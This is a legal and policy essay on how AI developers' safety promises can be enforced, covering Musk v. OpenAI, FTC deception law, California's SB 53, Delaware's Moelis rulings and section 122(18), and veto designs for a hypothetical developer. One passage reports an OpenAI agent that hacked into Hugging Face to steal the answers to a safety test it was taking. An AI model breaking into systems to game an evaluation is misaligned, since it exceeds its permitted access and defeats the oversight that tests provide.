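Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. He argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that the defendants had broken both promises. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

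Musk asked California's attorney general to join the lawsuit, but the office declined in April 2025. It did not see how the case would serve the public and thought Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier, Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI.

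In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor had no right to sue, in an order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's highest court, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, let a charity's trustees sue as well, partly because relying on one official had proved impractical. In 2005, another California court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery, after UCLA accepted the gift but did not appoint anyone suitably qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue on the same basis, even though he had sent much of his money through intermediaries that legally owned it.

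The judge left a jury to decide whether Musk had attached the two conditions. The evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B Corp is a type of business with social goals.) Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*), leaving the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

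The jury did not rule on the conditions because it found that Musk had sued too late. It reached its verdict on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jurors decided he had known of OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft was also too late.

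Musk said in a statement that he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn a finding about when someone learned something.

In Musk's case against OpenAI, a federal judge confirmed that donors can sue in California without the attorney general, although her ruling doesn't bind other courts. But donors may run out of time to sue. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known the full extent until 2023. A company may drift from its mission in steps that each look too small to justify a lawsuit, and a donor who waits for a large one may find that the time limit began running years earlier. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust claim, which is a strong practical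 reason to want a public enforcer.

Anyone who gives money to Larch's institute should therefore write the conditions into the gift agreement, so that nobody has to reconstruct them from old emails. The agreement could also require the institute to certify every year that it has met those conditions. A false certificate might support a new claim, and if no certificate arrived, the donor would know to act.

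### Turning a published promise into an enforceable one

A developer that is not controlled by a charity can still face a public enforcer if its safety promises mislead people. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC can act even if there is no contract and nobody paid for the promise.

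The FTC has used this law for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that typically lasts 20 years and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. An order of this kind would suit Larch's founders because a later board could not cancel it by voting.

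Suppose Larch advertises that its models will not help anyone, including its own staff, seize power, and then secretly gives the chief executive a copy that will. The advertisement has become false, and customers may have chosen Larch because of it. But if Larch first announces that it is ending the refusal, the new statement is true and the FTC has a much weaker case. The FTC can therefore use deception law to punish a company for secretly removing a safeguard, but mostly not for removing one openly. Deception law would be hard to use against Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because Anthropic announced the change and had always said it could amend the policy.

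State attorneys general are also using these laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its foundation under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) ties penalties more directly to a developer's own promises. It applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026, these larger developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can collect, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The developer may still amend the framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

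Larch could put the Coup Test in its framework, but a court might find that a coup falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers specific dangers such as help with making biological weapons. The penalty is also small for a company of Larch's size. If removing the refusal were worth $4 billion, the attorney general would have to prove 4,000 violations to offset the gain.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The dispute was partly about unclear wording, which the group argued OpenAI should have clarified before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary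 safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The attorney general's office would not discuss any investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

A more serious incident fell outside SB 53 entirely. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent spent several days hacking into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a safety test it was taking. OpenAI was not required to disclose this but did so voluntarily, and has since asked California for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. Public enforcers can respond to such an incident even when no specific rule covers it, but they may have to start by writing to the company.

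All these laws give a developer a reason to promise less. A lawyer who expects the FTC to read the safety policy will replace "we will" with "we aim to". SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but each developer chooses how demanding to make it.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26, while Anthropic was pitching its stock market listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies have received similar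 demands.

The demands for documents run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The FTC would need the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. It has not announced any charges, but a private holder without a right of inspection could not have obtained any of these documents before filing a lawsuit.

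Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. The FTC might ask for stronger safeguards, but it could also object to a safeguard. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

### When the public enforcer wants the safeguard gone

A public officer may have reasons to let a developer remove a safeguard. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and the federal government has already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Larch's refusal is meant to work even against a president. An enforcer who answers to that president might decline to sue if Larch removed the refusal, or might press Larch to remove it.

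Officials can also abandon a case for reasons that outsiders cannot check. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Musk of saving $150 million by disclosing his purchases of Twitter stock too late. In May 2026 it added a trust as a defendant and proposed a settlement that would drop its case against Musk himself. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the judge had expressed misgivings. The case did not involve AI safeguards, but Larch's founders should fear a similar reversal.

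An attorney general also has to think about jobs and voters. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he stopped the sale of Hershey in 2002. California's memorandum with OpenAI begins with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and economic growth in the state, and its first term is OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters there. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, called the settlement "a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Toberoff was arguing for his client, and nobody has shown that Bonta gave up a safety term to keep the headquarters. But the public can't rule it out, because the negotiation was private.

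These risks are a good reason not to rely only on a public enforcer, but a weaker reason to have none. Larch's founders could give several people the right to sue, such as the institute, a major donor and the attorney general of the state where the institute is based. If each had a 30% chance of failing to act, and those chances were independent, the chance of all three failing would be only 2.7%. For this safeguard, a state attorney general is probably a better choice than a federal agency, because the president cannot dismiss state attorneys general and voters in most states, including Delaware and California, elect them separately. However, any of the added enforcers could also sue to block a sensible correction. The judges in *Holt* were similarly worried about "harassing litigation" against charities, which is why they allowed trustees to sue, but not everybody.

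## Whether a determined board can undo the restriction

If an enforcer takes Larch to court, the board may argue that the promise was never valid because Delaware directors cannot sign away their power to run the company. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and it makes no exception for bylaws or contracts. But nearly every contract limits what a board can do later. A ten-year office lease, for example, is valid even if the next board wants to move. Judges have therefore had to decide which contracts restrict directors' power too much.

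### Contracts that tied directors' hands

In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), stockholders with just over half of an oil company's shares had agreed that eight of its fifteen directors would vote as a bloc. All eight had to vote as any seven of them decided, or as an arbitrator decided if seven could not agree. The Court of Chancery refused to uphold the agreement because it took from directors, in a very substantial way, their duty to use their own best judgment on management. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision on other grounds, but judges have continued to use that test.

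*Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998) is closer to a Ulysses contract, because the directors were restricting their successors. Quickturn had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. A bidder, Mentor Graphics, hoped to replace the directors with people who would cancel the plan. The sitting directors added a rule that a newly elected board could not cancel it for six months if doing so would help a bidder who had backed the new board's election. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule because such a limit on the board's authority has to be in the charter. Larch's founders want their restriction to last indefinitely, whereas Quickturn's covered one subject for six months.

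Judges more readily accept contracts that only make a decision expensive. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive could leave with a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had not given up their authority, even though the cost might discourage them from using it. A promise to pay if Larch removes the refusal is therefore less likely than a veto to conflict with section 141(a), although it may violate the rule against penalties.

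### The agreement at Moelis

The day before the investment bank Moelis & Company listed its shares in April 2014, it signed an agreement with a partnership controlled by its founder, Kenneth Moelis. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (Traynor, 2026), the agreement required the board to get the partnership's consent for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing officers, adopting a budget, amending the charter and agreeing to a merger.

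The partnership could also choose a majority of the candidates for the board. The board had to recommend these candidates to stockholders, replace any who left with the partnership's next choice, and give them a proportionate share of committee seats. It also had to try to keep to 11 members.

At first these rights added little to the founder's power, because his shares carried about 97% of the votes. By the time a pension fund that owned stock in the company sued in March 2023, his voting power had fallen below half, but he still had the vetoes.

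Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for the fund in February 2024, using a two-step test. He first asked whether the contract was an "external commercial agreement", which section 141(a) does not restrict, or an "internal governance arrangement", which it does. A bank that lends to a company may forbid it to borrow more in order to protect the loan. The Moelis agreement had no comparable business purpose, because its main function was to settle who would run the company.

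Laster then applied the *Abercrombie* test and found that most of the disputed terms limited the directors too much. He struck down the 18 vetoes and several of the rules on board seats, but left in place the founder's right to propose candidates. Cadwalader's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* quotes his answer to the point that such agreements were common: "When market practice meets a statute, the statute prevails."

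Laster thought the founder could have obtained most of these powers through the charter. Many charters let directors issue preferred stock and set its terms, which then become part of the charter. If Larch's charter gives the board this power, the directors could create the golden share without a new stockholder vote. Laster did not promise that every Moelis term would be valid in a charter, because a charter cannot override the statute's mandatory parts.

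Under the charter route, a stockholder could sue the institute for refusing consent against the company's interests. This is because, under section 141(a), if a charter gives some of the board's powers to another person, that person also takes on the accompanying duties. The golden share's terms should therefore describe the veto as a stockholder's right to withhold consent and state that the institute does not manage Larch.

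### What section 122(18) permits

Delaware legislators responded by introducing a bill in May 2024. The governor signed it in July, and it took effect on August 1. According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, lawmakers largely wanted to remove "the taint of facial invalidity" from such agreements. A contract is facially invalid if it could not operate lawfully in any circumstances.

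The new section 122(18) of the Delaware Code applies "notwithstanding" section 141(a). It lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders to do any of the following:

1. Restrict or prohibit its own actions.
2. Require the approval of named people or bodies before it acts.
3. Promise that it, or other people, will or will not do something.

The board sets the minimum that the company must receive in return, which could be just the stockholder's promise to do something. The contract cannot conflict with the charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

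If Larch's institute were neither a stockholder nor a prospective one, section 122(18) would not cover its contract. Larch would have to rely on its general power to make contracts, which contains no such exception to section 141(a), so the older cases would still matter and the result would be hard to predict. The institute could argue that the contract is commercial because Larch is paying for tests, and that a veto over one kind of release leaves the directors free to run everything else. The board could reply that a company does not normally need a tester's permission to sell its product, and that *Quickturn* also concerned a single subject.

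The founders could avoid most of this argument by giving the institute one share, since the section sets no minimum holding. An option to buy a share might also be enough, because Laster treats someone who receives an option as a prospective stockholder in his LinkedIn post *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?*.

The stockholder must also sign "in its capacity as such", and Larch's board might claim that the institute signed as a safety body that happened to own a share. The Court of Chancery took a generous view of a similar question in *Masimo v. Kiani* in April 2026. It held that the section covered a contract labeled an employment agreement because the founder had signed as a controlling and prospective stockholder, according to Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Applies Moelis Amendment to Enforce Forum Selection in Stockholder Employment Agreement* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because an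 institute with one share does not control the company. The institute's contract should state that it signs as a stockholder and tie the veto to the share.

The section also seems to allow one party to sign the contract and another to hold the approval right. A founder who owns stock could sign the contract and name the institute as the body whose approval Larch needs. But because the founder would then be the other party to the contract, the institute might be unable to enforce it unless the contract expressly gave it that right.

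### The Supreme Court's ruling and later cases

In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, holding that the pension fund had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the Moelis vetoes had been valid. The legislature had excluded lawsuits already pending on August 1, 2024, so the new section did not settle the case.

The justices' reasoning depended on the difference between void and voidable terms. A void term is one the company could not lawfully adopt by any route. The court's example was an insurance policy that amounts to a bet on a stranger's life. A term is voidable if the company had the power to adopt it but did so in the wrong way. The justices asked both sides which of the Moelis terms the company could have adopted properly. The company answered that it could have put all of them in its charter, and the fund could not name a mandatory rule that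 would have prevented this. The terms were therefore voidable at most.

A court can let a voidable term stand because the challenger waited too long to sue, but it can't do so for a void term. Under a doctrine called laches, someone who knows of a wrong and waits unreasonably long to sue can lose the claim. Delaware judges usually compare the delay with the time limit for a similar claim, which here was three years. The fund sued almost nine years after the signing. It argued that the agreement broke the law every day it remained in force. The justices ruled that signing it was a single act with lasting effects, and they cancelled the fund's $6 million award of legal fees.

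This ruling gives Larch's founders some protection. If they disclose the institute's veto clearly, stockholders who wait more than three years will probably be too late to challenge it as invalid on its face. The ruling may give less protection against Larch itself. Time limits usually restrict the person bringing a claim, so if the institute sued the board for ignoring the veto, the board might still argue in its defense that the contract is invalid. Traynor stressed that the court was not deciding whether the Moelis terms were enforceable. The institute could answer that Larch had accepted the contract by following it for years.

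The first refusal of consent may also create a new opportunity to sue. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ended a similar challenge to a founder's vetoes at BRP Group, an insurance business. The stockholder conceded that her general challenge was too late but said she could still contest how the vetoes worked in practice. *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (Ervine, 2026) explains that the court rejected this argument because she had not alleged that the founder's side ever used the vetoes. If Larch's institute blocked a valuable release, a stockholder could point to an actual use.

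The 2024 law covers contracts signed before August 2024 but not lawsuits already pending then, so sources that disagree about whether it is retroactive can both be right. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) says that it does not apply retroactively, while Morgan Lewis says that it generally does.

The decisions applying section 122(18) have so far mostly concerned where disputes should be heard. In *Masimo*, the court enforced a clause sending the case to California. It did not decide whether the founder's contract resulted from self-dealing, according to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Enforces Non-Delaware Choice of Forum in Corporate Governance Contract*. Two more opinions, in July and August 2026, concerned sending governance disputes to arbitration, according to Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes*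 (2026). No Delaware court appears to have used the section to enforce a veto that a company had tried to ignore.

### The same veto in five places

The table shows how a later board could try to escape the institute's veto, depending on where Larch's founders had put it.

| Location of the veto | Is it valid? | The later board's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes, but it gives the institute no legal right | Vote to change the policy |
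| Bylaw | Doubtful, because section 141(a) makes no exception for bylaws | Persuade stockholders to repeal it, or repeal it alone if the charter allows |
| Contract with the institute, which owns no share | Uncertain; more likely if the contract is narrow and has a real commercial purpose | Argue that it is invalid, or breach it and pay |
| Contract with the institute as a stockholder | Probably, under section 122(18) | Breach it and pay, or change the charter to conflict with it |
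| Charter, in the golden share's own terms | Yes, unless it conflicts with a mandatory rule | Find a gap in the wording, or get the institute's consent |

The doubt about bylaws comes partly from *CA v. AFSCME* (2008). A union pension fund had proposed a bylaw that would make the company repay the campaign costs of stockholders who won board seats. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the bylaw would be invalid because it could force directors to pay even when their duties required them to refuse. The legislature later allowed bylaws on that subject but has not passed a general rule allowing bylaws to bind a board's future decisions.

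A later charter amendment might defeat a veto that a stockholder holds by contract. Section 122(18) makes a contract term unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, and does not specify whether this covers conflicts created by later amendments. A charter provision that merely empowers the board to act does not create a conflict. But Larch's board and a majority of the stock might adopt an amendment forbidding Larch to seek any outsider's approval for a release, then argue that the institute's veto had lapsed. The contract should require the institute's consent to any such amendment. Putting the veto in the charter with its own class vote is safer, because a court might find that the amendment had overridden the consent requirement too.

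### How a board can get around a valid veto

A determined board may be able to avoid the veto by reading the restriction narrowly. Larch's draft forbids letting "anyone" use a model that has failed the Coup Test, so the board might give a failed model to an AI agent and argue that a program does not count as "anyone". It might also release a model just below the capability level in Schedule A. Suppose the schedule measured capability by the computing power used in training, and better methods halved the amount needed each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below a threshold set at today's figure.

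Delaware judges rarely add a term that the parties could have written themselves, so the founders should define "use" to include use by software and measure capability by what a model can do. They could also state that the clause covers doubtful cases, and have a neutral expert settle disputes within days while the model stays unreleased.

A board could also deprive the holder of money or usable information. Larch could pay the institute late, refuse to let it interview engineers, or attach 40,000 pages to a request for consent. Some of this would backfire under Larch's draft. If the Tester stopped work for lack of payment, new models could not be tested and Larch could not release them. But an institute short of money would struggle to inspect how Larch's researchers use models that have failed the test.

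The founders should therefore fund the institute in advance. If it needs $3 million a year and its investments earn 4% after inflation, an endowment of $75 million would cover its costs indefinitely. The ten-day limit for answering a request should start only when the institute has the information it needs. The terms should also list the records, machines and staff that it may examine, because a stockholder's ordinary right to inspect company records would probably not extend to a model's training logs.

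The board could also move the work to an affiliate. Larch's clause covers companies that Larch controls, so the board might license its training code to a joint venture in which Larch owns 49% and lend the venture its engineers. Courts usually treat each company as separate and seldom hold one to another's promises. Corporate groups can be complicated even when no one is trying to evade a restriction. For example, the public company that signed the Moelis agreement is a holding company, and a partnership beneath it runs the advisory business.

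The founders could forbid Larch from giving weights, training code, staff or large amounts of computing power to any AI developer that has not accepted the same restriction. They should also bind any parent company, since a restriction on Larch would not stop its parent from training a model elsewhere in the group.

If none of this works, the board can breach the contract and pay damages. According to the official synopsis of the 2024 bill, directors still owe fiduciary duties when they decide whether the company should perform a section 122(18) contract or breach it. Larch's directors might even claim that their duties required a breach, if the institute's provable loss was close to zero and the altered model was worth billions. But section 122(18) leaves remedies to the law that governs the contract, so the institute could ask a court to block the release.

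Breaking a charter restriction is more serious than breaching a contract. Traynor quotes an earlier decision that counts "acts specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void, so delay cannot excuse them. A company may also struggle to repair such an act afterward. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), a glass company issued shares after its founder, then the majority stockholder, had withdrawn his consent, and later tried to use a Delaware statute for correcting defective corporate acts. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the founder's challenge, reasoning that the statute was for mistakes, not for acts a stockholder had deliberately rejected.

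Outsiders who deal with the company have some protection, however. Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, a transfer is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it. A stockholder can still ask a court to block the transfer, which is another reason to give the institute a share. If the court blocks it, the court may award the other party compensation for its losses but not for the profits it expected.

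### Directors' freedom and credible promises

Sidley's *A Reminder of Board Primacy* (2024) describes the original Moelis decision as a reminder of the board's authority under section 141(a). Stockholders can replace directors who make bad decisions, but they usually cannot replace an outsider with a veto. If the outsider is wrong, the directors may get the blame for a decision they could not change. Directors also need to be able to respond to unforeseen events, which is a particularly strong objection to a permanent rule about AI.

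The opposing argument is that a company must be able to restrict its future directors if others are to rely on its promises. An investor might refuse to put in money without a veto over later borrowing, and a founder might refuse to list a company if its new owners could discard its original purpose. Moelis told the Delaware Supreme Court that vetoes like its founder's had always been lawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moelis Claims Invalidated Pact Was Always Legal in Delaware Law* (2025). Law professors filed briefs on both sides.

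The case for directors' freedom is stronger against the Moelis agreement than against the institute's veto at Larch. Kenneth Moelis could block a budget or the appointment of an officer, whereas Larch's directors would need the institute's consent only for a few acts connected with the Coup Test. The test itself could still be bad, but a duty to review it every two years would address that better than letting the directors ignore the institute.

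Delaware also has a financial interest in this debate, because it earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* connects the Moelis ruling to the state's efforts to keep those companies. Founders and controlling stockholders usually decide where a company incorporates, and the 2024 law gives them more freedom to write their own rules.

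A later controller of Larch could also use section 122(18). Its new board could give a friendly investor a veto over spending on safety tests, or over any rule that makes the model refuse more requests. The institute's contract should forbid Larch from signing a conflicting agreement, but the investor might say it had never seen that contract. If the charter required Larch to pay for the tests and keep the refusal, the veto would be unenforceable to the extent it conflicted with those duties.

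## Whether the parties can release each other

If Larch's board can't defeat the institute's veto in court, it can still ask the institute to give up the veto. If the institute agrees, Larch can remove the refusal without breaking any promise. OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have ended their AGI clause this way in April 2026, by agreeing on new terms.

A clause forbidding any change to the contract would not help, because the parties can cancel that clause along with everything else. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for New York's highest court in 1919, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce such a clause in a two-party contract.

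### Why both sides would agree to a waiver

Suppose Larch has promised to pay the institute $10 billion if Larch removes the refusal, that a court would enforce the whole sum, and that removal is worth $4 billion to Larch. Larch would lose $6 billion by removing the refusal and paying, so it won't, and the institute expects to receive nothing. But if the institute accepts $1 billion to waive the $10 billion payment, it gains $1 billion, and Larch can remove the refusal and gain $3 billion.

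Any price between zero and $4 billion would leave both Larch and the institute richer. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, describe two common assumptions about how people agree on a price. If Larch can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will pay almost nothing. If the two have equal bargaining power, they split the gain and the institute gets $2 billion. Raising the penalty to $100 billion would change neither figure, because the penalty only has to be large enough to stop Larch from acting without the institute's consent.

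The example so far ignores what the institute would lose by agreeing. A release is possible whenever the developer's gain from removing the safeguard exceeds the holder's loss from consenting. That loss includes offended donors, a damaged reputation and the value the holder places on the safeguard. If compensating the institute for all this would take $5 billion, Larch cannot profitably buy a waiver. But $1 billion would pay for a great deal of other work against coups, so the institute's directors could accept it in good conscience.

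A golden share has the same weakness, although it involves no penalty, because Larch can offer to buy the holder's consent.

### The problem in contract theory

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) illustrates the problem with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets somebody $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller seems to have to accept $16,000. However, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave the person who took the bet with nothing, and offer that person a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling concluded that contracts like this mostly move the negotiation to somebody else. They work if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to give way.

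Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, later applied the idea to a company that tries to scare off a competitor by signing a contract with its workers that commits it to high output. If everybody has the same information, the contract is useless, because the company and its workers would rewrite it once the competitor had arrived. If one side knows something the other doesn't, they may fail to agree on new terms, and the contract can hold. The institute might similarly turn down $1 billion because it can't tell whether removal is worth $1.5 billion or $40 billion to Larch. This protection is weak, since Larch could show the institute its accounts.

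Eric Maskin and John Moore studied how renegotiation affects contracts generally. A harsh penalty does not deter people who expect to negotiate it away, and they ask why people facing a bad outcome would not "simply tear up their contract". Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that fully rational people should be able to commit themselves not to renegotiate, while Moore and Oliver Hart have argued against this. In the legal literature, Jolls (1997) argued in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* that both parties may be better off if they can bind themselves to their original terms, and suggested that contract law could make this easier.

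Some proposals for binding corporate promises do not address release. In *Making Climate Pledges Stick*, Perez and Vandenbergh (2023) suggest that a company promising to cut its emissions should arrange an irrevocable letter of credit. If the company missed its target, its bank would have to buy carbon credits to cover the gap. They want somebody to be "motivated and able to enforce" the pledge, but do not explain what would stop that party from selling its consent to a cancellation.

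### Making the holder harder to reach

Odysseus's sailors were good holders because the wax stopped them from hearing him. They also had little reason to let him go, since they would probably have drowned with him if he had steered toward the Sirens, and they knew to untie him once the ship had passed the island. Larch's institute can't be shut off completely from what others tell it, because it has to hear about faults in the Coup Test. But the founders could limit what it can agree to, or make its agreement slower and harder to obtain.

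They could start by choosing a veto holder with more to lose. Schelling imagined specialist institutions whose business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. Suppose ten other developers each paid the institute $25 million a year to hold similar vetoes, and all would leave if it sold one. A sale would then cost the institute $250 million a year, worth $5 billion at a 5% discount rate, which is more than Larch could profitably offer. But because developers would choose the institute and pay its fees, it might compete for their business by being lenient.

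If the golden share's terms forbid payment for consent, the ban should cover the institute's directors and staff as well as the institute itself. It should also include jobs, research contracts and gifts to related charities for several years before and after a decision. Larch could still offer to adopt two other safeguards if the institute gave up this one. Such a trade might sometimes be worth making, but a board could use it to replace a rule that restricts the board with two that don't.

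Larch can't easily make its charter unchangeable, but it could give the golden share to a trust whose trustees have no power to consent to a weaker test. The share's terms should refer to this limit, so that Larch could not claim it relied on consent the trustees had no right to give.

Calling the trust irrevocable would not stop the parties from changing it. Section 3342 of title 12 of the Delaware Code lets a trust's creators, trustees and beneficiaries rewrite an irrevocable trust if they all agree, unless its terms expressly forbid this. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could object. If Larch had created the trust, a later Larch board could consent as its creator and would then need agreement only from the trustees and, probably, any enforcers. According to *Delaware's Modification by Consent Statute* (Thomas, 2017), the trustees have no duty to consent, so they could refuse.

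The trust's terms should therefore rule out section 3342 by name, along with the out-of-court settlements that section 3338 of the Delaware Code allows. Northern Trust, a trust company, lists other ways to change a trust, including mergers and "decanting", in which trustees move property into a new trust with different terms. The founders should forbid both. Davis suggests having a company create the trust and then dissolve, so that no creator remains to consent.

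**Many separate vetoes.** If 1,000 organizations each had a veto and each asked for $5 million, Larch would have to pay $5 billion for a change worth $4 billion. Larch and the institute could grant these vetoes without making every organization a party to the contract, because section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lets two parties promise something to an outside beneficiary and agree not to change the promise without the beneficiary's consent.

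Davis proposes a cheaper version, in which Larch would have to give its entire gain to a trustee if Larch and the institute agreed to a waiver. The trustee would hold the money for a large group, such as the members of a business association. The trustee could not waive the payment, and changing the trust would require every member's consent. Larch would gain $4 billion from removing the refusal, owe the trustee $4 billion and the institute $1 billion, and end up $1 billion worse off. But the trustee could act only against a legally binding waiver, so it would ordinarily have no claim if the institute quietly decided not to sue.

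**Court approval.** Founders could require a judge to approve any weakening, as the law does before a tax-deducted conservation easement can end. This is easier to arrange if a trust holds the share, because Delaware's Court of Chancery already supervises trusts. But judges rely on the parties to present both sides. If Larch and the trustees both wanted the change, nobody would oppose it in court, so the trust should pay a lawyer to argue against it.

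**Waiting periods and public notice.** Schelling describes a negotiator who can't offer more because the board cannot meet again for several months. Larch's terms could similarly delay any weakening for 180 days after the institute consents, and require the institute to confirm its decision at the end. If Larch had to announce the request on the first day, employees, customers and journalists would have time to object. But heavy criticism did not make Anthropic restore its promise to pause.

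### Pressure that does not involve money

A ban on paying for consent does not stop a holder who sincerely agrees with the board from consenting. The table shows how well each design guards against three other ways of obtaining consent.

| Design | Persuading the holder | Replacing the holder's directors | Claiming an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on payment | No protection | Little; friendly directors need no payment | No protection |
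| No power to waive | Strong | Strong, unless the new directors stop enforcing the restriction | Strong, even if the emergency is real |
| Many separate vetoes | Good, unless one argument convinces everyone | Good, if different bodies choose the holders | Good, but a real emergency may end before everyone answers |
| Court approval | Fair, if somebody argues the other side | Good | Uncertain; judges often defer to governments on security |
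| Waiting period | Good against panic, poor against lasting pressure | Weak, unless new directors must wait before voting | Good, but also delays help in a real emergency |
| Public notice | Fair; critics can answer the argument | Fair; outsiders may notice who has changed | Weak, if secrecy is part of the claim |

Persuasion is the hardest to guard against, because a good holder should listen to reasons. Larch's board might argue that its rivals have no such refusal, so keeping the refusal only sends customers to them. Anthropic made a similar argument about pausing, and it may have been right.

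The founders could list the arguments they expect and state that none is sufficient on its own. The list might include lost sales, a rival that lacks the refusal, a government's request, and the good character of the present board. The list would also help in court. As Davis explains, American judges can change a trust to deal with circumstances its creators did not anticipate, but this exception should not cover an inconvenience the creators had planned for.

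Replacing the institute's directors takes longer, but a patient board could do it by supporting friendly candidates. The founders could let directors vote on weakening a safeguard only after two years in office. If most of the directors had served less than two years, the deputy named in the golden share's terms could decide instead.

In an emergency, the institute's on-call officer could waive the 180-day wait and let a named agency use a less restricted model for 48 hours, on machines the institute can inspect. This permission would not change the test or cover Larch's own executives, and the institute would have to publish it within a month. A government planning a coup could still claim that its opponents were plotting one, so the officer should be free to refuse.

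### Why some power of release is necessary

If the parties could never release each other, they would stay bound even when they had good reason to change the agreement. For example, if the company, the institute and independent experts all think the test is wrong, they are probably right, but the company would still have to use it.

Commercial practice also supports letting parties change their agreements. Davis found no sign that anyone uses the trustee arrangement, although lawyers know its parts, and inferred that few businesses want contracts they can't change. Many government bonds once required every bondholder's consent to new payment terms. Since 2003, most new bonds issued under New York law have let a large majority decide, because a few holdouts could obstruct changes that nearly everyone else wanted.

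*Designing Contract Modification* (Choi and Triantis, 2025) recommends making contracts easier to change. If a contract sets damages below the real loss, one party can credibly threaten to breach, which encourages the other to negotiate. A duty to act in good faith limits how far the first party can exploit the threat. This may work well between a manufacturer and its supplier, but it would be dangerous for Larch because the board could credibly threaten the institute with a breach.

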